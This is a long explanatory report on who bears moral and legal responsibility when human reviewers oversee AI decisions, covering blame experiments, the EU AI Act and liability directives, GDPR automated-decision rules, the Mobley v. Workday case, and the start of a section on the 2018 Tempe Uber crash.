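| Active responsibility | People who see preventing harm as their job | A manager at a technology company sincerely believes that her product's effect on privacy is not her concern |

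The distinction helps show what blaming the clerk leaves undone. If the office disciplines her, it appears to have dealt with culpability. But the woman whose wages the software misread still does not know why it happened, and the engineers may still think clerks should catch such errors.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose addressing all four gaps by designing systems for meaningful human control. Baum, Kiener and colleagues set out the two conditions for such control in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026).

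The first is tracking, which means the system's behaviour has to change when the relevant human reasons change. A self-driving car that brakes for pedestrians and yields when it should is tracking the driver's immediate reasons. But if it drives as fast as it can when she wants to get home safely rather than quickly, it fails to track her plan for the trip.

The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person who helped design or operate the system understand what it can do and be in a position to take moral responsibility for it. The benefits office would meet this condition if, for example, a manager knew that the software misreads back payments, had the authority to stop using it for such claims, and accepted that this was her job. The clerk does not meet it, because nobody told her about the fault.

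Adding a human to the loop therefore does not guarantee meaningful human control. The software fails the tracking condition whenever it recommends refusing people whose income is low enough to qualify, and a clerk who approves nearly every recommendation does not change that. The theory also leaves open whose reasons the system should track. The office may want to save money while the claimants want accurate decisions, and the software could track the office's aim very well.

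### Is there really a gap?

The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that AI may cause harm for which nobody is to blame, but they do not think this is new or especially troubling. Bridges sometimes collapse even when engineers have taken every reasonable precaution. People accept this if the engineers have made the risk as low as they feasibly can, both overall and for each person exposed to it. Simpson and Müller would apply the same standard to machines that learn.

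Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this comes close to assuming the answer. Engineers broadly agree on what counts as reasonable care in building a bridge, but people disagree about what counts as reasonable care with AI, and without a standard nobody can say whether an accident was blameless. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci do agree that some gaps in culpability are unavoidable and acceptable.

Other critics argue that many people are responsible for the same harm, rather than no one. The benefits case fits this view well, because the engineers' screen and the manager's quota explain the wrong refusal without reference to unpredictable machines. So do Three Mile Island, where the managers knew about the clogging, and Flight 447, where Airbus knew about the sensors. A responsibility gap exists only if everyone took reasonable care and the harm happened anyway. That is possible, but an organisation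 should have to show it, because claiming that nobody could have known also helps it avoid blame.

### Does accepting the job mean accepting the blame?

Philosophers have defended versions of the idea that a reviewer who takes the job and the salary also takes the responsibility. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything done in a war. They suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever military robots do.

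Baum and colleagues defend a similar view about people who hand tasks to AI agents. In their example, an agent answers mail for the head of a research group, who cannot read every message before it goes out. Because she could set the agent's rules beforehand, she owes others an answer for what it does, even if she was not at fault. They call this strict moral answerability.

Neither theory gives an employer much support for blaming the clerk. Champagne and Tonkens have in mind someone of high rank, and Baum and colleagues someone who had the chance to take precautions. The clerk had neither. When she took the job, she may not have known that checking a file properly takes ten minutes. If these theories apply to anyone in the benefits office, they apply to its director, who chose to buy the software and could have tested it first.

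The clerk is still partly responsible for what she accepts. If she had the time and information to check a file and did not bother, she could not excuse herself by blaming the vendor. If she realises that the checks are hopeless, she arguably ought to tell her manager, although this is harder in an office that discourages bad news.

### The case for naming one person

There are good reasons to name someone even when many people contributed. Sparrow thinks the relatives of someone killed in war are entitled to know who was responsible and what the reasons were. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that people who can always escape blame have less reason to be careful. If an organisation spreads responsibility across a department, each member can assume someone else is checking.

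Aviation shows that naming one person as responsible can coexist with safety. Its rules have held the pilot in command responsible for decades, and Elish acknowledges that flying has become much safer over the same period, with help from automation. But aviation also relies on independent investigators who look for causes beyond the cockpit, as they did after Flight 447. Similarly, Kroll and colleagues report that organisations that run dangerous technology with few accidents make it clear who is accountable for each decision, but when something fails, they try to fix the system before they punish anyone.

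Longo expects blame to fall on the nearest operator unless the organisation has assigned responsibility to particular roles before anything fails. The choice of role matters, because naming the clerk gives the office little reason to change anything. It can replace her and keep the quota. If each refusal letter named the manager who sets the quota, the woman would know whom to ask, and that manager could give the clerks more than three minutes.

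## Whom do people blame in experiments?

The accidents Elish describes don't show how often people blame the operator too much, but experiments can test this more directly. Researchers write versions of a short story about an accident that differ in one detail, such as whether a person or a machine was driving. They show each version to a different group chosen at random. If the groups assign blame differently, the detail probably explains why.

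### Cars with two drivers

*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2020) reports an early experiment of this kind. The researchers asked 786 Americans to imagine a car with a main driver and a backup driver, whose job was to correct the main driver's mistakes. Either could be a person or a machine. In one story, the main driver failed to avoid a pedestrian and the backup failed to step in. Participants rated how much each driver was to blame for the death and how much each had caused it, on 100-point scales. The two ratings barely differed, so the researchers combined them.

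| Main driver | Backup driver | Rating of main driver | Rating of backup driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 74 | 74 |
| Person | Machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine | Person | 57 | 73 |
| Machine | Machine | 68 | 69 |

Participants rated machines 11 to 15 points lower on blame when the machines shared the car with a person, but rated people about the same whoever they shared it with.

In another story, the main driver was on a safe course and the backup driver swerved into a pedestrian. Participants blamed the backup driver heavily, whether it was a person (87) or a machine (84).

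A second experiment, with 779 people, compared shared cars with ordinary and fully autonomous ones. When both drivers in a shared car failed, the car or its maker received a blame rating of 60 or 49, depending on which driver was the backup. A fully autonomous car that made the same mistake received 76. The difference in blame between people and machines disappeared in a third experiment, where the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five. Participants rated the machines as competent as the people, so doubts about the machines' ability do not explain the result. The researchers left the reason open.

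Awad and colleagues feared that juries would be too lenient with carmakers. In 2025, a Florida jury in the Benavides case assigned a third of the fault to Tesla and the rest to the driver.

Later experiments have had mixed results. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, 198 people read about six crashes, each caused by a driver's mistake, and blamed machine drivers more than human ones. This conflicts with Awad and colleagues' finding that when only one driver is at fault, people blame humans and machines equally, but not with their finding about two drivers who both fail. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes a study in which people judged a crash more harshly if automation had caused it, and thought the victims deserved more compensation.

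A machine's involvement can reduce how much people blame a driver, but the size of the reduction varies between experiments. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, people held a driver about half a standard deviation less responsible for a crash when an AI assistant was switched on than when it was off. In Awad and colleagues' second experiment, sharing control with a machine lowered the driver's rating only from 76 to 73 or 70.

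The result closest to Elish's idea comes from *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022). People mostly blamed the driver even when they accepted that the automation had made it harder for the driver to take over.

### Nurses, hackers and loan officers

*In the loop, out of sync*, a 2026 conference abstract, describes two experiments with 780 people that tested whether people blame whoever had the most control. If they do, a reviewer's exact role should matter a great deal. In the case they judged, a hospital's AI system wrongly classed a patient as low priority, and the patient died. Participants rated the responsibility of the AI, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

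Participants rated the nurse about the same whether she had to approve every decision or only stepped in when necessary. Her rating changed sharply only when she had no part in the decisions. Baum and Laux treat approving and intervening as fundamentally different, but most participants apparently did not.

The second experiment varied whether the system met the tracking and tracing conditions for meaningful human control. When it did not, participants blamed the IT staff and the board more but did not blame the nurse any less. By analogy, if the woman who lost her flat exposed the benefits office's quota, people might put some blame on the manager without blaming the clerk any less.

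People may blame whoever carried out the harmful act. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), an AI told a person to make money, and the person decided to do it by hacking banks. Participants gave the person 94 points of blame and the AI 25. When the AI did the hacking, they blamed the AI more. A clerk who presses Approve may therefore be blamed for a harmful letter, because pressing the button is the last visible act before the letter goes out.

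Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, studied mistakes that nobody could trace to one member of a team. In their scenario, a bank's auditors found that a team of two had approved loans improperly. Participants divided the responsibility on a slider, where 50 meant an even split. In one of the four experiments, 602 people judged an employee who worked with either an AI or a human colleague. They gave the employee about 65 points when the partner was an AI and between 51 and 54 when it was a person. It made little difference whether the team had falsified clients' finances or misnumbered some files.

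The effect also appeared when participants imagined being the employee, although people usually try to avoid blame. In the first experiment, they gave themselves 48 points when working with an AI and 41 when working with a colleague, so they still put slightly more than half on the AI. They saw the AI as less free to decide, which statistically explained part of the effect. Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister the experiments, that is, publicly commit to their analysis beforehand. Participants also used a slider with only two parties, so they could not blame the bank or the vendor.

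### Whether overseers feel responsible

An overseer's own sense of responsibility matters too, because someone who feels responsible may check more carefully. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. In each emergency, the screen listed six possible actions, and the participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A support system greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the group.

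People with only one available action felt less responsible for a crash than everyone else. They also felt that they had done less to cause it and understood it less well. People with two actions felt about as responsible as people with six, so narrowing the choice made little difference until only one action was left. Participants could still reject everything, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions.

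In each of the first nine emergencies, a correct action was available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, although some looked plausible. Participants rated their responsibility after this failure. The experiment therefore shows how responsible people feel when the support fails and they cannot save the drone, but not how responsible they would feel if they had followed bad advice and ignored a better option.

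Ratings of the developer did not differ significantly between the groups. The paper's summary reports the same for the AI, but its detailed results include a significant difference between the group with one action and the group with six. Faas and colleagues did not test why the ratings changed so little. One possible reason is that participants rated each party on a separate seven-point scale, so they could give themselves less responsibility without giving anyone else more. Nyilasy and colleagues' slider would not have allowed this. If real overseers react the same way, an organisation that removes their choices may make them feel less responsible without leading anyone to hold the vendor more responsible.

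Restricting people to one action made the drone safer. They made better decisions than the groups with two, four or six actions, which did about as well as one another. In this task, the design that prevented the most crashes also left the overseer feeling least responsible.

### When people cannot blame the AI

Courts cannot find an AI at fault, so jurors who blame one must reassign that blame. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how jurors do this. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two cases of accidental harm each, drawn from four stories about generative AI. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the AI's user and the AI itself. About 36% gave the AI some fault in at least one story. The researchers then explained that an AI cannot be legally at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

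In one story, an editor uses an AI system on an author's confidential manuscript, and the text leaks. Three participants began with exactly the same division and ended with different ones:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One participant's second answer | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Another's | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| A third's | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

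The first moved all the AI's fault to the deployer. The second kept the other parties' shares of fault in roughly the same proportions. The third more than doubled the victim's fault, although the facts had not changed.

In 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI, the victim or the user received at least some of the AI's share of the fault. That figure is based on the assumption that the deployer should receive all of the AI's fault, which many people would dispute. In 27% of cases, the victim or user still received more fault than they would under a proportional division like the second participant's.

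Nguyen and colleagues also told some participants about rules that make a small change in fault very costly, such as one that denies compensation to a victim who is at least half at fault. Few people changed their answers enough to affect the outcome. One of those few reduced the victim's fault from 50% to 49% and gave the same reasons as before.

### Doctors who overrule an AI

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) examined whether it is riskier for a doctor to follow an AI's advice or to overrule it. About 2,000 American adults were given a scenario in which an AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a dose five times as large. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

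Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with Americans in 2023. Sorting both sets of results by the dose that the patient received separates the effect of the dose from the effect of the AI's advice:

| Dose given | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
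| Standard (2020 survey) | 5.8 | 4.6 |
| Unusual (2020 survey) | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| Standard (2023 survey) | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Unusual (2023 survey) | 5.2 | 4.7 |

In 2020, the doctor scored about 1.2 points lower when she went against the AI, whichever dose she gave, and about 0.7 points lower when she gave the unusual dose. The pattern was the same in 2023, but going against the AI lowered her score by only about 0.4 points. Two surveys are not enough to tell whether people had become less impressed by AI or the samples differed.

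Tacconelli and colleagues also asked 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on experts they appoint. The physicians were more lenient overall, but they too gave their lowest rating to a doctor who rejected the AI's recommendation of the standard dose.

The penalty for overruling an AI looks larger in radiology. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed something on a scan. For a missed brain bleed, just over 56% sided with the patient when the story did not mention AI, half when an AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three quarters when the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed. A radiologist who makes the same mistake as the AI thus seems much safer legally than one who wrongly overrules it.

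When the radiologist and the AI had both missed the bleed, telling participants how often the AI's all-clears were wrong reduced the share who sided with the patient against the radiologist from a half to a third.

People also blamed a radiologist less if she had read the scan before seeing the AI's result. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people judged a radiologist who had dismissed an AI's correct warning of a brain bleed. About 75% sided with the patient if the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the warning, compared with 53% if she had also read it beforehand. Yet in the heart-sound trial by Schlicker and colleagues, doctors who made their own judgment before seeing the AI's were no more accurate. A hospital that adopted the two-step procedure could therefore protect its radiologists from lawsuits without catching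 more errors. Nobody knows whether reading twice would help a radiologist if the AI had also missed the bleed (AJMC, 2026).

A doctor who is confident that the AI is wrong should still overrule it. Her legal risk is the chance that she harms the patient multiplied by the chance that a jury then finds her liable. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of being found liable after a harm is 50% if she followed the AI and 75% if she overruled it. Overruling it then reduces her legal risk whenever it makes harm more than a third less likely. If she is less sure, and overruling the AI would make harm only a fifth less likely, overruling it would still be better for the patient but would increase her legal risk.

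This gives reviewers a reason not to do the job their employers supposedly want them to do. Grayson Baird, one of the radiology researchers, points out in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that when radiologists go along with false alarms, patients have to undergo needless tests.

### Anger and trust

Nyilasy and colleagues' first experiment involved discriminatory lending, but it measured responsibility rather than anger. Yochanan Bigman and colleagues studied anger in eight experiments, mostly about companies that discriminated against women in hiring. People were less outraged when an algorithm had discriminated than when a person had, because they were less likely to think the algorithm was prejudiced. They were also less willing to hold the company legally liable. A company that automates its hiring might therefore face less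 anger for the same unfair result.

Trust follows a different pattern from blame. Awad and colleagues cite earlier research in which people lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who had made the same mistake. In experiments on government services, Chiara Longoni, Luca Cian and Ellie Kyung told participants about a failure by either an algorithm or an official. Participants were more inclined to expect the same failure from another algorithm than from another official, because they thought of algorithms as more alike. A careful vendor may therefore lose trust when a competitor's algorithm fails.

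People who have little trust in an AI do not always want a doctor to ignore it. Participants in Tobia and colleagues' study judged most leniently the doctors who had followed the AI's advice, even though following it had harmed the patient each time.

### What a short story leaves out

Almost all these experiments tell participants what happened, whereas in a real case the two sides argue about it. Tobia and colleagues point out that real jurors would hear opposing experts on whether the doctor should have trusted the AI. Jurors also discuss the case with one another, and their verdict costs somebody money. Most participants answered alone, online, after reading a few paragraphs. Many did not read closely. Of the 2,060 people who finished Tobia and colleagues' survey, 693 failed comprehension checks and were excluded.

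Most malpractice claims also settle before any jury hears them. The experiments can still matter in those cases, because lawyers settle partly based on what they think a jury would do. But the experiments are weaker evidence of how often real patients would win than of whether a detail, such as a second reading of the scan, can change people's judgments.

The experiments reveal even less about whom victims blame. The participants had not lost a flat or a relative, and they could read in a paragraph what the nurse, the designers and the board had each done. A victim may start with only a letter and the name of the person who signed it.

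## How does the law divide responsibility between vendor, deployer and reviewer?

When a victim has only a refusal letter, lawyers usually try to sue someone other than the clerk who signed it, because a clerk has little money and her employer normally has to pay for her mistakes at work. The victim can also sue the employer for its own conduct, or sue the vendor, but has to prove something different for each claim.

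| Route | What the victim has to show | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Someone who owed her a duty of care took less than reasonable care and so caused the harm | Whoever was careless |
| Product defect | The product was less safe than people can rightly expect, and this caused the harm | The vendor |
| Employer's liability for staff | An employee wrongfully caused the harm while doing her job | The deployer |
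| Agency | One company did something unlawful while acting on another's behalf | The company it acted for, and sometimes the agent too |

### Reasonable care, and who ends up paying

Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, explains reasonable care with a formula named after the American judge Learned Hand. A party is negligent if it fails to take a precaution when *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm and *L* is the size of the loss.

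The formula gives different answers for the benefits office and its clerk. A proper check takes ten minutes instead of three. If a clerk's time costs the office £24 an hour, the extra seven minutes cost £2.80. Suppose a proper check would reveal one wrong refusal in every hundred, and a wrong refusal costs the claimant £3,000 on average. The expected loss is £30 per refusal, so the office is negligent if it does not allow the extra time. But the clerk could not have checked all 150 of her files properly, because that would have taken 25 hours.

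Htin cites the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's principle that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. The vendor might have prevented the harm more cheaply than the deployer or the reviewer, by labelling back payments on the screen.

Courts rarely have such neat figures, and the woman who lost her flat might not win anyway. English courts, for example, seldom award damages for purely financial loss caused by carelessness, and they are cautious about making public bodies pay for how they run a benefits scheme. She might get her money sooner by appealing against the refusal.

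If several parties are at fault, a court can divide the loss between them. American lawyers call this comparative fault, and the victim's own carelessness can reduce what she receives. Suppose that the woman does win, and that the court puts her loss at £20,000 and the fault at 50% for the office, 40% for the vendor and 10% for the clerk. The final bill may look quite different:

| | Share of the fault | After the office pays for its clerk | If the office has also indemnified the vendor |
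|---|---|---|---|
| Office | £10,000 | £12,000 | £20,000 |
| Vendor | £8,000 | £8,000 | £0 |
| Clerk | £2,000 | £0 | £0 |

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses. Here the office promised to cover any claims against the vendor over the software, so the vendor pays nothing although it was 40% at fault. A customer with more bargaining power might have got an indemnity from the vendor instead.

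Vendors also use disclaimers, such as a term that makes the customer responsible for checking every output. These terms bind the office but generally not the woman, because she never agreed to them. She can still sue the vendor, and if a customer that agreed to indemnify the vendor goes bankrupt, the vendor has to pay any damages itself. *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris, advises employers who buy hiring software to review their warranties, indemnities and rights to audit it.

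### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act (2024) gives vendors and deployers duties that apply before anyone is harmed. Its main rules on human oversight cover high-risk systems, which include software that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for benefits.

*Article 14* (European Commission) deals with the vendor's design. The vendor must make effective oversight possible, through features of the system, measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

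- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- interrupt the system safely.

The benefits software lets the clerk override it, but the words "income above limit" do not help her interpret its output.

A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Lawmakers can waive this rule for police, border and asylum authorities if they consider it disproportionate, although a false match there could lead to someone being detained.

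*Article 26* (European Commission) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the vendor's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell people when it uses the system to help make decisions about them. If it has reason to believe that the system is dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, it must report this and stop using the system.

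It is unclear whether an office could still give a clerk only three minutes per file. A clerk without enough time arguably lacks "the necessary support", but Article 26 sets no minimum time and leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources. Neither article puts a duty on the clerk personally.

A deployer can take on the vendor's duties as well as its own. Under *Article 25* (European Commission), this happens if the deployer puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a benefits office would take on the vendor's duties if it set up a general-purpose chatbot to assess claims. Deployers often assume that compliance is "the vendor's job", according to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* (IAPP).

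The original vendor then legally stops being the provider of that system. Under amendments from 2026, it must give the new provider technical documentation, information about known failures, and access for testing, unless it clearly specified that its system was not to become high-risk. The benefits office could therefore have all the duties of a provider without any right to help from the company that built the chatbot.

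Contracts have a limited effect on these roles. Stephenson Harwood's *The roles of the provider and deployer in AI systems and models* (2024) says that whether a company is a provider or a deployer depends on the facts. Slaughter and May's *EU AI Act provider briefing* (2026) notes that some official guidance suggests vendors may not be able to protect themselves just by forbidding certain uses in their terms.

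These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, as in benefits or hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

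Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same, so a benefits office that bought its software in 2026 might have until that date. Once the rules apply, a breach can lead to a fine, but the Act gives victims no right to compensation.

### Compensation for defective software

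The EU's main new law on compensation is the revised Product Liability Directive (European Union, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, 2024). It covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026 (European Parliament, *Liability for defective products*). Software counts as a product, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer (DataGuidance, 2024). A victim must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the vendor was careless.

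Under the directive, a reviewer's mistake does not reduce what the vendor owes the victim, and the vendor cannot exclude its liability to her by contract. If a defective diagnostic program injures a patient, she can claim the full amount from the vendor even if her doctor should have caught the error. The vendor would do better to argue that the program was not defective, because its makers designed it as an aid for doctors and warned that it makes mistakes. A human in the loop can thus help the vendor by lowering the level of safety people can expect from the program.

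According to Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive*, defects in AI can be hard to prove, so the directive gives victims access to evidence and lets courts presume some facts unless the vendor disproves them. For example, a court must presume a defect if the vendor doesn't disclose relevant evidence, or if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. Once Article 14 applies, a vendor that ignores it may therefore be easier to sue. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim still has to show that a defect or its causal role is likely.

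Businesses worry that national courts will interpret these presumptions differently. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that a business group has asked the European Commission for guidance. National laws are also at different stages. By July 2026, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had adopted theirs and twelve other countries had drafts, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*.

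The directive would probably not help the woman who lost her flat. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination by itself. She would have a claim only if she had also suffered one of the covered harms, such as an illness caused by losing her home.

A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue deployers and others for negligence involving AI. The European Commission's 2022 draft would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and sometimes presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. Negligence claims therefore still depend on each country's own law.

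In any case, the draft would not have helped much where a human reviews an AI's output. It excluded harm that occurs when an AI only gives advice and a person then acts on it, on the grounds that the victim can trace such harm to a human act, which in the benefits case is the clerk's click.

### When a human's presence changes which rules apply

Data-protection law gives deployers a reason to add a reviewer even if she catches no errors. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. Deployers can make such decisions only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. These restrictions do not apply if a human takes a real part in the decision.

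European privacy regulators have tried to prevent token reviews. Their guidance says the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The benefits clerk has the authority, but she does not have time to consider all of it.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice went further in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a score for how likely that person was to repay. The applicant asked SCHUFA for details of the score, but SCHUFA refused to give them in full and argued that the bank had made the decision.

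The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew "strongly" on it. Had the court ruled otherwise, only the bank would have made a decision, and it could not have explained the score because only the agency knew how the score worked.

By the same reasoning, a court might treat the software's recommendation as the decision if the benefits clerks approve nearly everything. The judgment does not settle how often they would have to agree with it. SCHUFA also processed the applicant's data itself, whereas a vendor might only sell software that the office runs. If so, the woman would have a claim against the office but perhaps not the vendor.

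The GDPR gives people a right to compensation, including for financial loss. If the woman lived in the EU and no law authorised the office to refuse claims automatically, this might be her best route.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a decision as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. The Act also lets organisations make many more decisions automatically, as long as they inform the people affected and let them object, ask for a human to intervene and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. The Act gives organisations less reason to add a token reviewer than the old rules did, but they can still avoid these safeguards if a reviewer's involvement counts as meaningful.

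California's privacy regulations have a more detailed test. A person counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. From January 2027, companies have extra duties if they make important decisions, such as those about jobs or loans, without such a person. A company that gave its staff the clerk's screen and quota would probably fail the second part of the test. But a company could pass by having its staff read more documents, without measuring how many errors they catch.

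Some laws still apply when a human is involved in the decision. California's rules against employment discrimination also cover software that only helps a person decide, and some states have separate rules on who must review an insurer's refusals.

### Suing the vendor as the employer's agent

The American case *Mobley v. Workday* concerns whether a vendor can be liable for decisions that employers make with its software. Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening tools and was rejected every time. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. He sued Workday, not the employers, for discrimination.

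*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) allowed the case to continue. Three federal anti-discrimination laws define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer. Judge Rita Lin held that a vendor can be such an agent if employers delegate one of their traditional functions to it, such as rejecting applicants, whether the vendor uses people or software to do it.

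Lin asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor whose software secretly rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college. Employers using the software would not know this, so they would not be discriminating intentionally, and if the vendor could not be liable either, nobody would be. The European court had worried about a similar gap in the SCHUFA case.

The ruling does not cover every vendor. Lin relied on Mobley's claim that Workday's software recommends some candidates and rejects others, instead of just applying the employers' criteria "in a rote way". A vendor whose software only checks whether applicants hold a licence the employer requires would probably have a stronger defence.

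Her order also explains why an individual supervisor is not personally liable under two of these laws. In an earlier case, an appeals court reasoned that Congress had exempted small employers, so it could hardly have meant to make individual employees liable. The court also thought that an employer who has to pay for discrimination will stop its staff from discriminating. Lin found that neither reason protects Workday, because it is not an individual with limited resources and, according to Mobley, its customers do not tightly control it. If Mobley is right, both the vendor and the employer can be liable under federal law, but the recruiter who clicks Reject cannot.

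At this stage, a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true, so Lin did not find that Workday's software discriminates. Later rulings have widened the case:

- In May 2025, she let Mobley invite other applicants to join his age claim, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports.
- In March 2026, she rejected Workday's argument that the federal age-discrimination law did not cover job applicants in this kind of claim (HR Dive).
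- In June 2026, she allowed claims under California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, explain that under this law an agent is liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customer is liable.

In July 2026, Lin refused to let Workday appeal before the case ended, and the two sides were still gathering evidence, according to *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (Mealey's, 2026).

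The applicants cannot get some of that evidence. In May 2026, another judge ruled that Workday did not have to hand over its bias-testing data, because its lawyers had curated the data and legal privilege protected it, as *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) reports. The applicants may therefore win the right to sue the vendor but struggle to prove what its software did.

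### Who should pay when people cannot resist automation bias?

Under Article 14, reviewers must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, but bad advice from a chatbot misled even the physicians who had taken a course on AI. The article leaves open who should compensate the victim if a reviewer knows about the bias and approves a wrong output anyway.

Like Green, Htin criticises lawmakers for requiring oversight that people cannot reliably provide, and adds that a regulator who requires this is "effectively mandating a breach of duty".

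This overstates the law. Negligence law requires only reasonable care, so a reviewer does not breach her duty by missing an error that most careful people would miss. The AI Act also places its oversight duties on organisations. Htin's point about hindsight is stronger. Once a court knows that an output was wrong, the error can look easier to catch than it was.

Htin also argues that the Learned Hand formula fails when an AI detects patterns that a doctor cannot see. The doctor cannot check such an output, so the burden of precaution, *B*, is effectively infinite. But this is true only of the doctor's check, because the hospital could still test the system on its own patients and track its results with a finite burden.

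Lawmakers could avoid these difficulties by making vendors pay for harm even if nobody was careless. Htin objects that this would burden developers with risks they could not foresee and could discourage open-source projects.

A rule that made the vendor pay for every missed cancer could deter the use of a system that helps radiologists find more cancers. In the Swedish breast screening trial, radiologists working with AI missed about 195 of every 1,000 cancers, compared with 262 for radiologists without it. Under such a rule, the vendor would pay for all 195, with no reduction for the 67 extra cancers that radiologists found with the system's help. Without the AI, a hospital would pay only for misses that involved negligence, so the safer system could cost more to use.

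This objection applies less to the Product Liability Directive, because a vendor pays only if its product is defective. A program that helps radiologists find more cancers may well be as safe as people are entitled to expect, even though it misses some. The directive also exempts free, open-source software that developers supply outside any commercial activity.

Htin would keep negligence but define reasonable care more precisely. Deployers would have to design the reviewer's job around what people can do. For example, a court might have judges write down their reasoning before they see a risk score. Deployers would also have to train staff to respond when the system fails. If an AI caused harm that nobody could explain, courts would presume that the developer was negligent unless it had followed a recognised safety standard. Developers and deployers would both have to monitor the system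 and report failures.

These rules would give companies clearer incentives, but following a standard does not guarantee safety. In the heart-sound trial, for example, recording a judgment first did not make doctors more accurate. Under a negligence rule, the victim also bears the loss if everyone took reasonable care. Anyone who prefers negligence to strict liability has to explain why the victim should bear that loss when she had even less power than the reviewer to prevent the error.

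## Who has answered for failures of supervised and remotely assisted cars?

Courts and investigators know more about crashes of supervised cars than about mistaken refusals of benefits, because the cars record what their sensors detected, which pedal the driver pressed and sometimes where the driver was looking. In Arizona and Texas, prosecutors have used these records to charge drivers but not companies. Victims' families have also sought money from the companies.

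### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Uber had developed the software and ran the test, so it was both vendor and deployer.

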